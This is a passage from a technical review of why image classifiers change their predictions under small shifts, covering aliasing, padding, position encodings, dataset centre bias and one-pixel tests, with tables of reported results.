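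Vision transformers have a similar weakness, because they cut the image into square patches and a small shift changes what falls into each one. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) defines the "phase" of the patch grid as its horizontal and vertical offset. Patches 16 pixels wide have 16 × 16 = 256 possible phases, and again this number stays the same when the image gets larger.

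### When pooling makes a network invariant

Many networks end with global pooling, which averages or sums each feature over all positions. Azulay and Weiss prove that this makes the output invariant to shifts if the positions the stride keeps are enough to reconstruct the ones it discards.

Let r(x) be the response of a feature at position x. If the network keeps every position, a shift of the image only moves the responses around, so their sum stays the same (ignoring the borders). Now suppose the network keeps only the grid positions xᵢ, but that weighted sums of the kept responses give all the others:

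r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

The weight B depends only on how far x lies from the grid position. Adding up both sides over all x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is the same number for every grid position. The left-hand side does not change when the image shifts, so the sum over the kept positions cannot change either.

By the sampling theorem, this kind of reconstruction is possible when the feature map contains no detail too fine for the stride. Anti-aliasing, the standard way to remove such detail, blurs the map before sampling it. Zhang puts a blur between the two steps of max-pooling. In the example above, averaging with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ before keeping alternate entries gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The two rows still differ, but both now add up to 3.

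### How a ReLU undoes the benefit

Blurring would prevent aliasing if networks were purely linear, but they also contain non-linear steps, most often a ReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero. Azulay and Weiss use a single bright pixel to show how the ReLU brings the aliasing back. In their example, the layer blurs with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and then keeps every second value.

| Step | Original position | Moved by one pixel |
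|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 6 |

With the blur, both signals sum to 8 after sampling, as intended. The threshold then removes the first signal and leaves only the peak of the second. A standard ReLU would also subtract the threshold of 5, leaving 1 instead of 6, but the two sums would still differ. A better blur does not solve the problem. Even with the ideal filter from signal theory, which makes both sampled signals sum to exactly 1, a threshold between about 0.64 and 1 removes one signal and keeps the peak of the other. Whether a real network is affected depends on the weights and thresholds it has learned.

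Training on shifted copies helps a network learn to prevent aliasing, but some parts of the network cannot learn to blur at all. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) points to the shortcut links in ResNets, some of which combine a stride of 2 with filters one pixel wide. Such a filter can only rescale each value, so it can't average neighbours, whatever the training data. Training also does little to encourage blurring. When Zhang let a CIFAR-10 network adjust its blur filters during training, accuracy held up but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

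Other designs avoid the problem without relying on a fixed blur. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) has each layer keep whichever set of alternate positions has the most energy. When the image moves by one pixel, that set moves with it, so the layer keeps the same values. This works for whole-pixel shifts, but fractional shifts require interpolation, which changes the values themselves. The XCiT-Nano variant that Michaeli and Soudry built on this principle had 100% consistency under whole-pixel shifts and 87.5% under half-pixel shifts. Their alias-free version, which also controls the fine detail that non-linear steps create, reached 99.2% and 98.7%. Its ordinary accuracy matched the unmodified model's, and its worst-case accuracy under whole-pixel shifts was 69.9%, 19 points above the unmodified model's. All of these models took in images of the same size, so resolution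 does not explain the improvement.

### Why blurring helped more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet

Zhang added the same blur to networks for both datasets. The last column shows how much of the disagreement between shifted copies the blur removed. In the first row, for example, disagreement fell from 11.9% to 3.7%.

| Network | Consistency without blur | With blur | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
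| VGG on CIFAR-10, no shifts in training | 88.1% | 96.3% | 69% |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, shifts in training | 96.6% | 98.4% | 53% |
| VGG on ImageNet | 89.24% | 91.35% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 89.20% | 91.31% | 20% |

ImageNet training includes random crops, so the second row is the fairest comparison for the last two. The gap is still large, which might seem to suggest that aliasing is mainly a problem of small images.

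Differences in how the images were shifted and in the number of classes are better explanations. The CIFAR-10 test used wrap-around shifts, which keep every part of the picture, so only aliasing can change the prediction. On ImageNet, Zhang moved a cropping window, which changes what appears at the edges, and no blur can make a network ignore that change. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, which probably makes close calls between two labels more common.

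Zhang also left the first strided layer of the ImageNet ResNets unblurred to save computation, but this can't explain much of why the gains on ImageNet were modest. VGG downsamples only through its five max-pooling layers, all of which he blurred, and it gained no more than ResNet-50 did. Azulay and Weiss attribute the modest gains to the ReLU. That may well be part of the explanation, but the CIFAR-10 networks contain ReLUs too, so the ReLU alone can't explain why the gains were smaller on ImageNet.

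### Networks without strides

The simplest way to prevent aliasing is to avoid strides, so that the network keeps every position. Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with strides and one without. Both had an accuracy of about 80%, but the one without strides never changed its prediction when the image moved by a pixel. It can't have learned this invariance from examples, because the test images were pictures shrunk to sizes it had not seen in training and placed on a black background. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, confirmed the result with a three-layer network, which changed its prediction for 0% of shifted CIFAR-10 images as long as the picture stayed within the canvas.

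This is strong evidence that low resolution alone doesn't cause instability under whole-pixel shifts, because the instability disappeared even though the images were still at CIFAR-10's usual low resolution. The question remains open for rotations, which blend pixels and turn features to angles that the filters may not detect.

The drawback of removing strides is the extra computation, which grows with the size of the image. Zhang estimates that removing them from a VGG network would multiply the computation in its later blocks by 4, 16, 64 and 256. This is practical at 32 pixels but hardly at 224, so the most reliable protection against shifts is easier to build for low-resolution images.

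### Smooth images and sharp images

Resolution could still matter indirectly, because recording the same scene with more pixels makes neighbouring pixels more alike. Mouton and colleagues call this similarity "local homogeneity" and argue that it determines how much blurring a stride needs. They tested networks without global pooling, whose final layer takes each position as a separate input. Strides can help in such a network because strides with a combined factor of 8 reduce an 8-pixel shift of the input to a one-position shift of the final map.

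They compared the network's outputs before and after random shifts of up to 10 pixels, using a similarity score that is 1 when the outputs point in the same direction. On MNIST, strides helped even with pooling windows of 2 by 2 pixels, and a combined stride factor of 8 raised the score from 0.25 to 0.45. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.61 with the same windows. Strides helped there only with larger windows, and the score rose from 0.62 to 0.79 with 5-by-5 windows.

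The explanation is that digits are smooth and photographs are not, which implies that a photograph stored with more pixels should suffer less from aliasing at the first stride. This is reasonable but untested, since Mouton and colleagues did not vary the resolution of either dataset. It also may not hold for later strides, which sample the network's own feature maps, because those can be sharp even when the image is smooth. Smoothness also did not predict which dataset was more stable overall. MNIST had much lower stability scores than CIFAR-10 with 2-by-2 windows, although its canvas was smaller (40 pixels versus 52), so the same shift was relatively larger.

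### Experiments that change the resolution

Few experiments retrain a network on the same photographs at different resolutions, and the best of them measures accuracy on untransformed images. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several input sizes and tested each version at several sizes.

| Trained at | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 | Tested at 224 | Tested at 384 |
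|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 63.2% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 23.8% |
| 128 pixels | 48.3% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 69.6% |
| 224 pixels | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| 384 pixels | 12.6% | 48.0% | 70.5% | 78.2% |

A network trained at 224 pixels loses 48 points when tested at 64. Retraining at 64 recovers 34 of them. So most of the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test resolution, and only about 14 points from having fewer pixels. An experiment that shrinks the test images without retraining mixes the two effects and will make low resolution look far worse than it is.

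Even when the training and test input sizes are equal, objects tend to look smaller in testing, because standard training enlarges a random region of each photograph while standard testing uses a large central crop. Touvron and colleagues calculate that an object appears on average about 0.8 times as large in testing as in training. For a network trained at 224 pixels, enlarging the test images by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, to 280 pixels, should correct this. Of the sizes they tried, 288 worked best, raising accuracy from 77.0% to 78.4%. When they trained with crops of a fixed size, the mismatch largely disappeared, and the gain from enlarging the test images shrank by more than half.

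They also increased the test images' resolution one pixel at a time. Accuracy rose and fell irregularly, with drops at multiples of 32, which is ResNet-50's combined stride. Changing the size by a few pixels can therefore change accuracy because of how the image fits the grid, and this effect could account for some of the difference between two arbitrarily chosen resolutions.

*Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, 2026) contains the largest recent comparison of models. Kirupakaran shrank the input to 20 ImageNet classifiers and recorded the smallest scale at which each kept a set share of its original accuracy. More accurate models tolerated more shrinking (the correlation between accuracy and smallest scale was −0.89), and including the number of parameters barely improved the prediction. On his fitted line, a model with 70% accuracy needs 74% of the original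 scale and one with 80% accuracy needs 61%. Because he did not retrain the models on the smaller images, the results reflect tolerance to a mismatch between training and test scale as much as tolerance to missing detail.

For transformers, patch size matters as well as resolution. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) separates the effects of the two in a pair of experiments. In one, the input shrank from 224 to 14 pixels and the patches from 16 pixels to 1, which kept the number of patches at 196. Accuracy held steady at first and then fell as the images lost information. In the other, the input stayed at 64 pixels, and smaller patches always improved accuracy. A transformer may therefore do badly on small images because its patches are too coarse. These experiments also measured accuracy, not stability.

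Two studies measure something closer to stability. Djolonga and colleagues used video datasets in which a prediction counts as correct only if the classifier is also right on up to ten frames before and after. Higher test resolution, sometimes with brief retraining at that resolution, substantially improved this score for small networks but did not help larger ones. Accuracy on the central frames alone also rose, so the small networks may have become better at recognising the objects without becoming more stable.

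The MNIST experiment by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues is the nearest thing to a controlled test of how resolution affects stability under shifts. They used images 56, 128 and 256 pixels wide and shifted them by up to 10, 25 and 50 pixels respectively, close to a fifth of the width each time. The higher the resolution, the more accuracy an ordinary VGG-16 network lost.

The network's design probably explains this. VGG-16 halves the width of its feature map five times, which leaves about 1 position at 56 pixels, 16 at 128 and 64 at 256. Its final layers read each position separately, so larger images have more places where a digit can appear unexpectedly. With global pooling, which ignores position, the loss at 128 pixels never exceeded about 4 points. It is also unclear whether the researchers enlarged the digits along with the canvas. If they didn't, a 50-pixel shift would move a digit much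 further relative to its size.

The strongest hint that higher resolution helps with rotation is that networks retained more of their accuracy on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10. STL-10 images are three times as wide, so they should lose less detail to interpolation when rotated. But the networks' earlier training on ImageNet could also explain the difference.

A cleaner experiment would shrink ImageNet photographs to 32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels and retrain the same network at each size. The test images would be rotated either before shrinking, which avoids nearly all interpolation loss, or after shrinking, which includes it. The difference in retained accuracy between the two would measure the damage from interpolation, and any remaining difference between sizes would come from the resolution itself or from how the network's strides fit it.

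## What happens when training objects are mostly in the centre?

The photographs in most datasets show the main object near the middle. A network trained on them gets few examples of objects near the edge, and it may learn to use position as a clue to the label. Networks trained only on centred objects can fail almost completely on objects near the edge. Networks trained in the usual way on ImageNet lose much less accuracy in well-controlled tests, probably because random cropping during training varies the objects' positions.

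### Measuring centre bias

The simplest way to measure where objects appear is with a heatmap. Annotators draw a box around each object, and the heatmap shows how often the centre of a box falls in each part of the image. In ImageNet's validation photographs, *Corner Cases* found most box centres around the middle, some along the horizontal and vertical axes, and very few in the corners.

*Corner Cases* also gives each class a centre score. For a class with M images, where image i contains Nᵢ objects, the score is

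C = (1/M) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ (1 − dᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the image to the centre of object j. If distances are measured as fractions of the image's width and height, the score runs from 0.5 (every object's centre is on the border) to 1 (every object is centred).

Suppose a class has two photographs, each 400 by 300 pixels. The first has one object centred at (300, 150), which is off-centre horizontally by a quarter of the width, so it scores 0.75. The second has an object exactly in the middle, which scores 1, and another at (240, 60), which is off by 0.1 horizontally and 0.3 vertically and scores 0.7. The second photograph therefore averages 0.85, and averaging the two photographs gives the class a score of 0.80.

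Large objects get high centre scores almost automatically. ImageNet's bounding boxes cover about half the image on average. A box with the same proportions as the image and half its area is 71% as wide and 71% as high, so its centre must be within 0.15 of the middle for the box to fit in the frame. Its score is therefore at least 0.85. Toyshop, the class with the largest objects, has the highest centre score, and volleyball has the lowest.

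*HiddenObjects* (Schouten, Siglidis and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps of object locations across datasets. Objects were strongly concentrated in the middle of the image in COCO, VOC 2012 and ImageNet-Det, three collections for training object detectors, but not in ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. The comparison is visual and doesn't correct for object size. Large objects dominate both VOC and ImageNet-Det, so some of their central concentration is unavoidable.

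Position also varies by class. Schouten and colleagues had an image generator try to insert objects at 1,004 places in each of about 27,000 scenes, and kept the attempts in which a detector found the object. Benches and boats ended up mostly near the bottom and kites nearer the top. The generator had learned from photographs on the web, so these positions probably reflect how people photograph such things. Such differences between classes may matter more to a classifier than centring, because a network could learn that something near the top is more likely to be a kite, whereas position doesn't help predict the label if every class is centred.

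### Test sets that favour the centre

A test set with the same bias as the training set will not reveal the weakness. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in six test sets by measuring where classifiers find useful information. They resized each image to 36 scales and, at each scale, cut out a 224-pixel square around each point on a 3-by-3 grid. They then removed redundant combinations of scale and point, and counted an image as solved at a point if the classifier labelled it correctly at any of the remaining scales.

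The central point solved the most images on all six test sets. For ResNet-50, its lead over the worst of the other eight points was only about 1 to 5 percentage points on ImageNet and most of the other sets. The lead was about 25 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and 23 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual viewpoints.

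Object size can explain why ImageNet's gap is smaller than its heatmap might lead us to expect. A centred box covering half the image's area extends from 15% to 85% of the width and height, and the outer grid points lie at 17% and 83%. An object that fills this box covers all nine points, so a crop around any of them contains part of it. ObjectNet's gap is large because its photographs come from smartphones and are tall and narrow, which leaves much of the frame without the object.

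Enlarging the centre of each ImageNet-A photograph raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Some gain was expected, because the set's creators had selected photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, and almost any change to the input would correct a few of those errors. But ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which are of similar or lower quality, scored only 1.4% and 2.7% with the standard crop, so selection is unlikely to explain most of the gain. A new model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet by giving more weight to the centre of the picture, without getting any better at recognising odd objects or poses.

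### How padding reveals position

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, but at the border, part of each filter extends past the image. Most networks fill the missing positions with zeros, which is called zero padding.

In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed that a convolutional network can learn to detect a picture's position. They trained a network with one convolutional layer to distinguish images with a picture in the top-left corner from images with the same picture in the bottom-right corner. The network made no errors, although it should have done no better than guessing because it ended with global max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response and discards its location.

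A row of six pixels shows how this can happen. The filter below replaces each value with its right-hand neighbour.

| Step | Bright pixel on the left | Bright pixel on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| After the filter | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Largest value | 0 | 1 |

The filter shifts everything one place to the left. This pushes the left-hand pixel out of the row but keeps the right-hand one in it, so the largest value now depends on which side the pixel was on.

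Deeper networks can do this far from the border. Ten such layers erase anything that started within ten places of the left edge, and after several strided layers, one place in the feature map corresponds to many pixels of the original image. Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded their test images with increasingly wide black borders, and a ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart at 128 pixels from the edge. No pixel in a 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from the nearest edge. Filters trained on ImageNet worked further from the edge than random ones, so ordinary training seems to strengthen the position signal.

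Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, measured the position signal by training a small extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the features of frozen networks trained on ImageNet. Predicted and true positions had a correlation of 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. On completely black images, which contain no clues to position, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.99. Without a network underneath, the extra layer had a correlation of about zero. The correlation rose with depth, from 0.10 in VGG-16's first block to 0.66 in its fifth, as one would expect if every padded layer adds to the signal. An earlier paper, *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), found that removing the zero padding from VGG-16 made position much harder to recover.

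A network can contain position information without using it. To test whether networks do use it, Kayhan and van Gemert built a task in which each image showed a red block and a green block, and the label depended only on which block was on the left. In training, one class always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom, so vertical position also predicted the label. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

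| Border treatment | Same arrangement | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With zero padding, the network relied almost entirely on height and got nearly everything wrong when the arrangement was reversed. Leaving out the padding was even worse, because the filter then never centres on the outermost pixels and uses them less often than the rest. Wrap-around padding takes the missing values from the opposite edge. Full convolution computes a response wherever the filter overlaps the image, even partly, so it uses every pixel equally often. Both methods remove the clue to height, so the networks had to solve the real task, which they did imperfectly.

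The benefit was smaller on photographs. Kayhan and van Gemert trained ResNets on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and measured consistency under diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. Full convolution raised consistency from 86.4% to 88.4% for ResNet-18 and from 90.8% to 91.7% for ResNet-101. Zhang's anti-aliasing blur raised ResNet-18's consistency to 88.3%, and using both methods raised it to 90.0%. The combined gain of 3.6 points is nearly the sum of the separate gains (2.0 and 1.9), which suggests that padding and aliasing are largely separate causes of instability.

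### Position encodings in vision transformers

Vision transformers get position information by design. Their main operation, attention, lets each patch of the image collect information from the others, but it does not depend on where the patches are. Designers therefore include a position encoding, usually a set of numbers, learned in training, that the network adds to each patch according to its place in the image.

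Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, tested how much of this information remains in the network's output. They used 100 microscope images of materials, which have no natural top, bottom or centre, and tried to predict each patch's coordinates from a weighted sum of its features. They fitted the weights on about 2.5% of the patches and tested them on the rest. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average position, and negative for worse ones.

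| Model | Trained with | Microscope images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small) | unlabelled images | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 (small) | unlabelled images | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Masked autoencoder | unlabelled images | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| CLIP | captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |

A few of DINOv2's output features encoded almost nothing but position, rising steadily across the image whatever it showed. DINOv3 scored even higher, although its newer "rotary" encoding represents the offset between two patches instead of their absolute places. The training task seems to matter more than the encoding, since the masked autoencoder and the ViT-B trained on labels scored differently despite having the same size and the same kind of encoding. Choosing one label for a whole image requires little information about where each patch was. SAM was also trained on labelled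 data but scored 0.77, which fits this explanation because its task, outlining objects, does require positions. However, SAM started out as a masked autoencoder, so the position signal may be left over from that stage.

Position information can distort a model's predictions. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a simple program on DINOv2's features to label parts of a battery electrode, and its labels depended partly on how far left or right each part was. To fix this, they retrained DINOv2 to reproduce its old features with an encoding called ALiBi, which reduces the attention between two patches in proportion to the distance between them. They measured distance with wrap-around, so that no patch is closer to an edge than any other. R² fell to −0.06, while performance on standard tests of labelling photographs pixel by pixel stayed about the same. The modified model did worse on objects that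 filled a large part of a high-resolution image.

The study did not test whether moving an object changes a classifier's answer. The low scores of CLIP and the label-trained ViT-B therefore don't show that these models treat all positions equally. Position may influence which patches the network attends to in earlier layers and leave no trace in the final features of each patch.

### Digits trained in the centre or at the edge

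Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, controlled the position of training objects by pasting MNIST digits onto ImageNet photographs. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to find and name the digit. Five were trained on digits in the central 30% of the image (measured along each side) and five on digits outside the central 70%. Every digit was fully visible.

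| Training position | Loss in the centre | Loss at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.0004 | 6.97 |
| Edge | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |

The centre-trained networks' loss was 6.97 at the edge, more than 16,000 times as high as in the centre. The ratio is so large partly because the loss in the centre was close to zero. But a loss of 6.97 is very bad in itself, equivalent to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 0.1%, compared with 99.96% in the centre. The edge-trained networks' loss not quite doubled when the digits moved to the centre.

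Most of the centre-trained network's failure at the edge came from the zero padding. Szabó and Horváth repeated the centre training with wrap-around padding instead of zeros, and the loss at the edge was then only about 0.0016, even though the digits had as little variety as before. A network that never trains on objects near the border can't learn to ignore how the padding affects its features there. Edge training was also more varied, which may explain some of the asymmetry. The central 30% of each side covers only 9% of the image's area, while the region outside the central 70% covers 51%.

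Under a milder restriction, with training digits kept within the central 60% of the image, losses still began to rise well before test digits reached the edge. At 80%, losses rose only in the outermost band. Szabó and Horváth conclude that common datasets are centred enough to cause such failures. That conclusion is too strong, because common datasets have some objects near the edge and these training sets had none.

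### Moving ImageNet objects to the boundary

Szabó and Horváth also tested three public ImageNet classifiers. They chose 10 images from each of 10 classes and shifted each one by hand, with wrap-around, until the object touched the image boundary. The first column of figures gives accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set, and the second gives accuracy on the 100 shifted images.

| Network | Ordinary images | Object at boundary |
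|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.8% | 7% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.1% | 5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.1% | 3% |

The small sample is a less serious problem than the way the classes and shifts were chosen. Even for VGG-16, which got 7 of the 100 images right, the 95% confidence interval extends only to about 14%, so chance alone can't explain a drop of more than 60 points. But ten hand-picked classes may not represent the other 990, and making the shifts by hand leaves room for choosing the most harmful ones. The two columns also cover different images, although Szabó and Horváth say that the networks did well on the 100 originals.

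The wrap-around shift is the biggest weakness. Suppose an object fills the middle third of a photograph. Moving it to the right-hand edge means shifting the picture by a third of its width. The old left and right edges then meet in a visible seam a third of the way across, and the middle of the picture shows background that used to be near the left edge. The classifier has to deal with an off-centre object, a false edge and a rearranged scene at once. Szabó and Horváth argue that the seam is harmless because small shifts also create one and barely changed the predictions. But a small shift puts the seam close to the border, where it is much less likely to matter.

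The two remedies don't separate these causes. Retraining on images with random wrap-around shifts raised accuracy on the boundary images to between 61% and 66%, but it exposed the networks to seams as well as off-centre objects. Wrap-around padding without shifted training images raised accuracy to between 65% and 68%. This padding treats the left and right edges of every image as joined, so a wrap-around shift makes little difference to the network. Its success on the shifted images is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise objects near the edge of real photographs.

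Tests without a wrap-around shift found much smaller losses. When *Corner Cases* moved pasted objects from the centre to a corner, keeping each object's own background, five pretrained networks lost between 0 and 16 points. Pasting has its own flaws, but it keeps the scene in order and the whole object in view. The drop to between 3% and 7% is best treated as the result of an unusually harsh test, not as an estimate for ordinary photographs with the subject near the edge.

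Szabó and Horváth found a smaller drop for an object detector, Mask R-CNN, again with wrap-around shifts. Its average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, fell from 33.6% to 15.6% when they moved a randomly chosen object in each COCO image to the boundary. The shift did not affect objects covering more than a quarter of the image.

### Centre bias in CLIP

CLIP and similar models also do better when objects are in the centre. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them on 418 photographs of a small object on, under or beside a table or chair. The models chose among four captions, which named the small object, the furniture, both (the right answer) or something else. The 105 photographs with the object on the furniture counted as central and the other 313 as off-centre.

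Every model did worse on the off-centre photographs, by between 17.5 and 56 percentage points. OpenAI's larger CLIP fell the least, from 94.2% to 76.7%. A small OpenCLIP model, an open reproduction of CLIP, fell from 65.7% to 10.5%. Eight of the 17 models scored lower on the off-centre photographs than the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have systematically chosen a wrong caption, such as "a chair".

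These photographs differ in more than position. A mug on a table may be larger, less hidden or more typical of captioned pictures than a mug under it. Leaving out the "under" photographs changed the results little, but the remaining photographs still differ in more than position. Chew and colleagues therefore built a second test, GRID, which places a small picture of fixed size on a textured background, in either the central cell or the outer ring of a 7-by-7 grid. The table compares the average scores of the four models they tested most closely.

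| Test | Centre | Off-centre | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with furniture | 77.6% | 41.3% | 36.3 points |
| GRID | 25.5% | 22.1% | 3.4 points |

The gap between central and off-centre accuracy is about a tenth as large in the controlled test on GRID as it is on the photographs. Scores on GRID are low throughout because the pictures are tiny, which leaves less room for a gap, but the drop is also smaller in relative terms. Off-centre accuracy is 87% of central accuracy on GRID and 53% on the photographs. Most of the large gap must therefore come from something other than position. Competition between objects is a good candidate, since each GRID picture has only one object and the photographs always include a large piece of furniture as well.

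Chew and colleagues blame the class token, an extra element in many CLIP models that collects information from all the patches and becomes the description of the whole image. Its attention was concentrated on the centre. When they broke the description down into a weighted list of words, "dog" was high on the list for a photograph with a dog in the middle but disappeared when the dog was near the edge. Other patches in the last layer still attended to the off-centre objects, so the information seems to be lost when the class token combines the patches.

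They tried two remedies that need no retraining. The first uses a separate detector to find objects and draws red boxes around them. This raised off-centre accuracy on the photographs by an average of 7.7 points but lowered it for some models, and it widened the gap on GRID. The second stops the class token from attending to itself in the last layer and scales up its attention to the patches to compensate. This raised off-centre accuracy on the photographs by an average of 8.9 points across the four models, with gains ranging from 0.6 to 17.3.

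However, the second remedy can't correct a preference for the centre. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.5 to itself, 0.4 to the central patches and 0.1 to the outer ones. After the change, the central patches get 0.8 and the outer ones 0.2, which is still a ratio of four to one. On GRID, accuracy rose slightly in both positions and the gap stayed at 3.4 points. The remedy makes better use of all the patches, so its success is weak evidence that the class token's attention causes the centre bias. Chew and colleagues also did not retrain any model on less centred images, so we don't know whether the training photographs cause the bias.

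### Learning from varied positions

The clearest evidence that varied positions help comes from *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021). They trained networks on small items, such as digits, clothes and rendered 3D objects, always at the same place on the left of a large black canvas. They then tested the networks on the same items all over the canvas. Most networks that started from random weights recognised the items only near the training position. Networks that had first trained on ImageNet did much better at new positions. With handwritten letters, for example, VGG-16 averaged 84% accuracy across the canvas with ImageNet training and 5% without it, while chance was 3.8%.

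Biscione and Bowers suspected that ImageNet training helped because random crops move the objects around. To test this, they replaced ImageNet with simple items scattered across the canvas. After training on scattered letters and then on digits at a single place, VGG-16 recognised the digits across the canvas 97% of the time, so what it had learned about position carried over to new classes. This fits the finding by Engstrom and colleagues that removing random crops from ImageNet training made networks more vulnerable to shifts. It also helps explain why training on ImageNet's centred photographs leaves networks less vulnerable to shifts than training on the centred digits did.

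Covering the whole canvas is not enough if each class appears in only one area. In another experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed two letters in each, so the training images covered every area but each letter appeared in only one. The network recognised letters only in their own areas, and the training did not carry over to digits. When they restricted some letters to one quadrant and placed others everywhere, the network still did not fully recognise the restricted letters elsewhere. A heatmap of all object centres can therefore look even when a network trained on the dataset learns no invariance. Invariance depends on the spread of positions within each class, which the class-by-class centre score comes closer to measuring. That score can still mislead, because a class that always appears in the same corner has a low score despite having no variety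 in position.

Cutting objects out of real photographs and pasting them elsewhere adds variety to their positions. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) did this for ImageNet, putting each object at a random place on a background from which software had removed the original object. They report that training on these images reduced centre bias. It also raised ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points for a large vision transformer (from 75.3% to 79.8%) but by only 0.5 for ResNet-50. A bigger gain for transformers is plausible, since they don't apply the same filters at every position and have to learn more about shifts from their data. But the method also changes each object's size and background, so the gain can't be attributed to position alone.

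Later training can weaken a network's ability to recognise objects in different positions. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on 3D objects scattered over the canvas until they reached at least 95% accuracy, then continued training with the same objects in a single position. Accuracy over the whole canvas fell to 80%, and the networks' internal features for the same object in different positions became less similar. Fine-tuning a public model on a small set of centred photographs could have the same effect, unless the objects' positions also vary during fine-tuning.

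## Do object size and familiar composition matter?

ImageNet classifiers make many more errors when the object is small. Their predictions also change more often after a one-pixel shift when a picture looks unlike their training images. Unfamiliar composition may not be what causes this instability, because unfamiliar pictures are also harder to recognise, and a small change to the image can more easily alter a low-confidence prediction.

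### Training on close-ups

Azulay and Weiss hypothesise that a network trained on random crops learns to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble its training photographs. Random cropping shows the network each training photograph at many positions. They point out that it can reach zero training error by classifying these shifted copies correctly, and that nothing penalises it for changing its answer when other pictures are shifted.

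Photographers' habits of composition make a dataset's images alike, an effect called photographer's bias. Azulay and Weiss measured it in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers by marking the dogs' eyes. The eyes' position shows where the face is, and the distance between them shows roughly how large it is (although the distance also shrinks when the dog turns its head). Almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face, so a network could classify them perfectly while being stable only for a narrow range of face sizes. After a statistical test on all the ImageNet categories, Azulay and Weiss called the dataset "extremely biased" in the sizes and locations of its objects.

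### Four one-pixel tests

Azulay and Weiss tested 1,000 random ImageNet photographs in four ways:

- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to fit the network, then do the same with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
- Black embedding: shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black canvas 224 pixels wide, then move it by one pixel.
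- Inpainted embedding: do the same, but fill the canvas with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the picture.
- Rescaling: leave the embedded picture in place and change its size by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

They did not search for a harmful change, as an attacker would. They used six pretrained networks, three from the software library Keras and three from PyTorch. The table shows how often the answer changed in two of the tests for every network except InceptionResNetV2 from Keras.

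| Network | Crop | Black embedding |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

The often-quoted figure of 30% is therefore the top of the range. The two versions of ResNet-50 have nearly the same design and were trained on the same dataset, yet under the crop test one version's predictions changed more than twice as often as the other's. Details of training or software can evidently matter as much as the choice of network.

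All five networks' predictions changed two to three times as often with embedded pictures as with crops. This fits the hypothesis, because crops keep objects at about the sizes they had in the training images, while embedding makes them much smaller.

### Changing the size of the embedded picture

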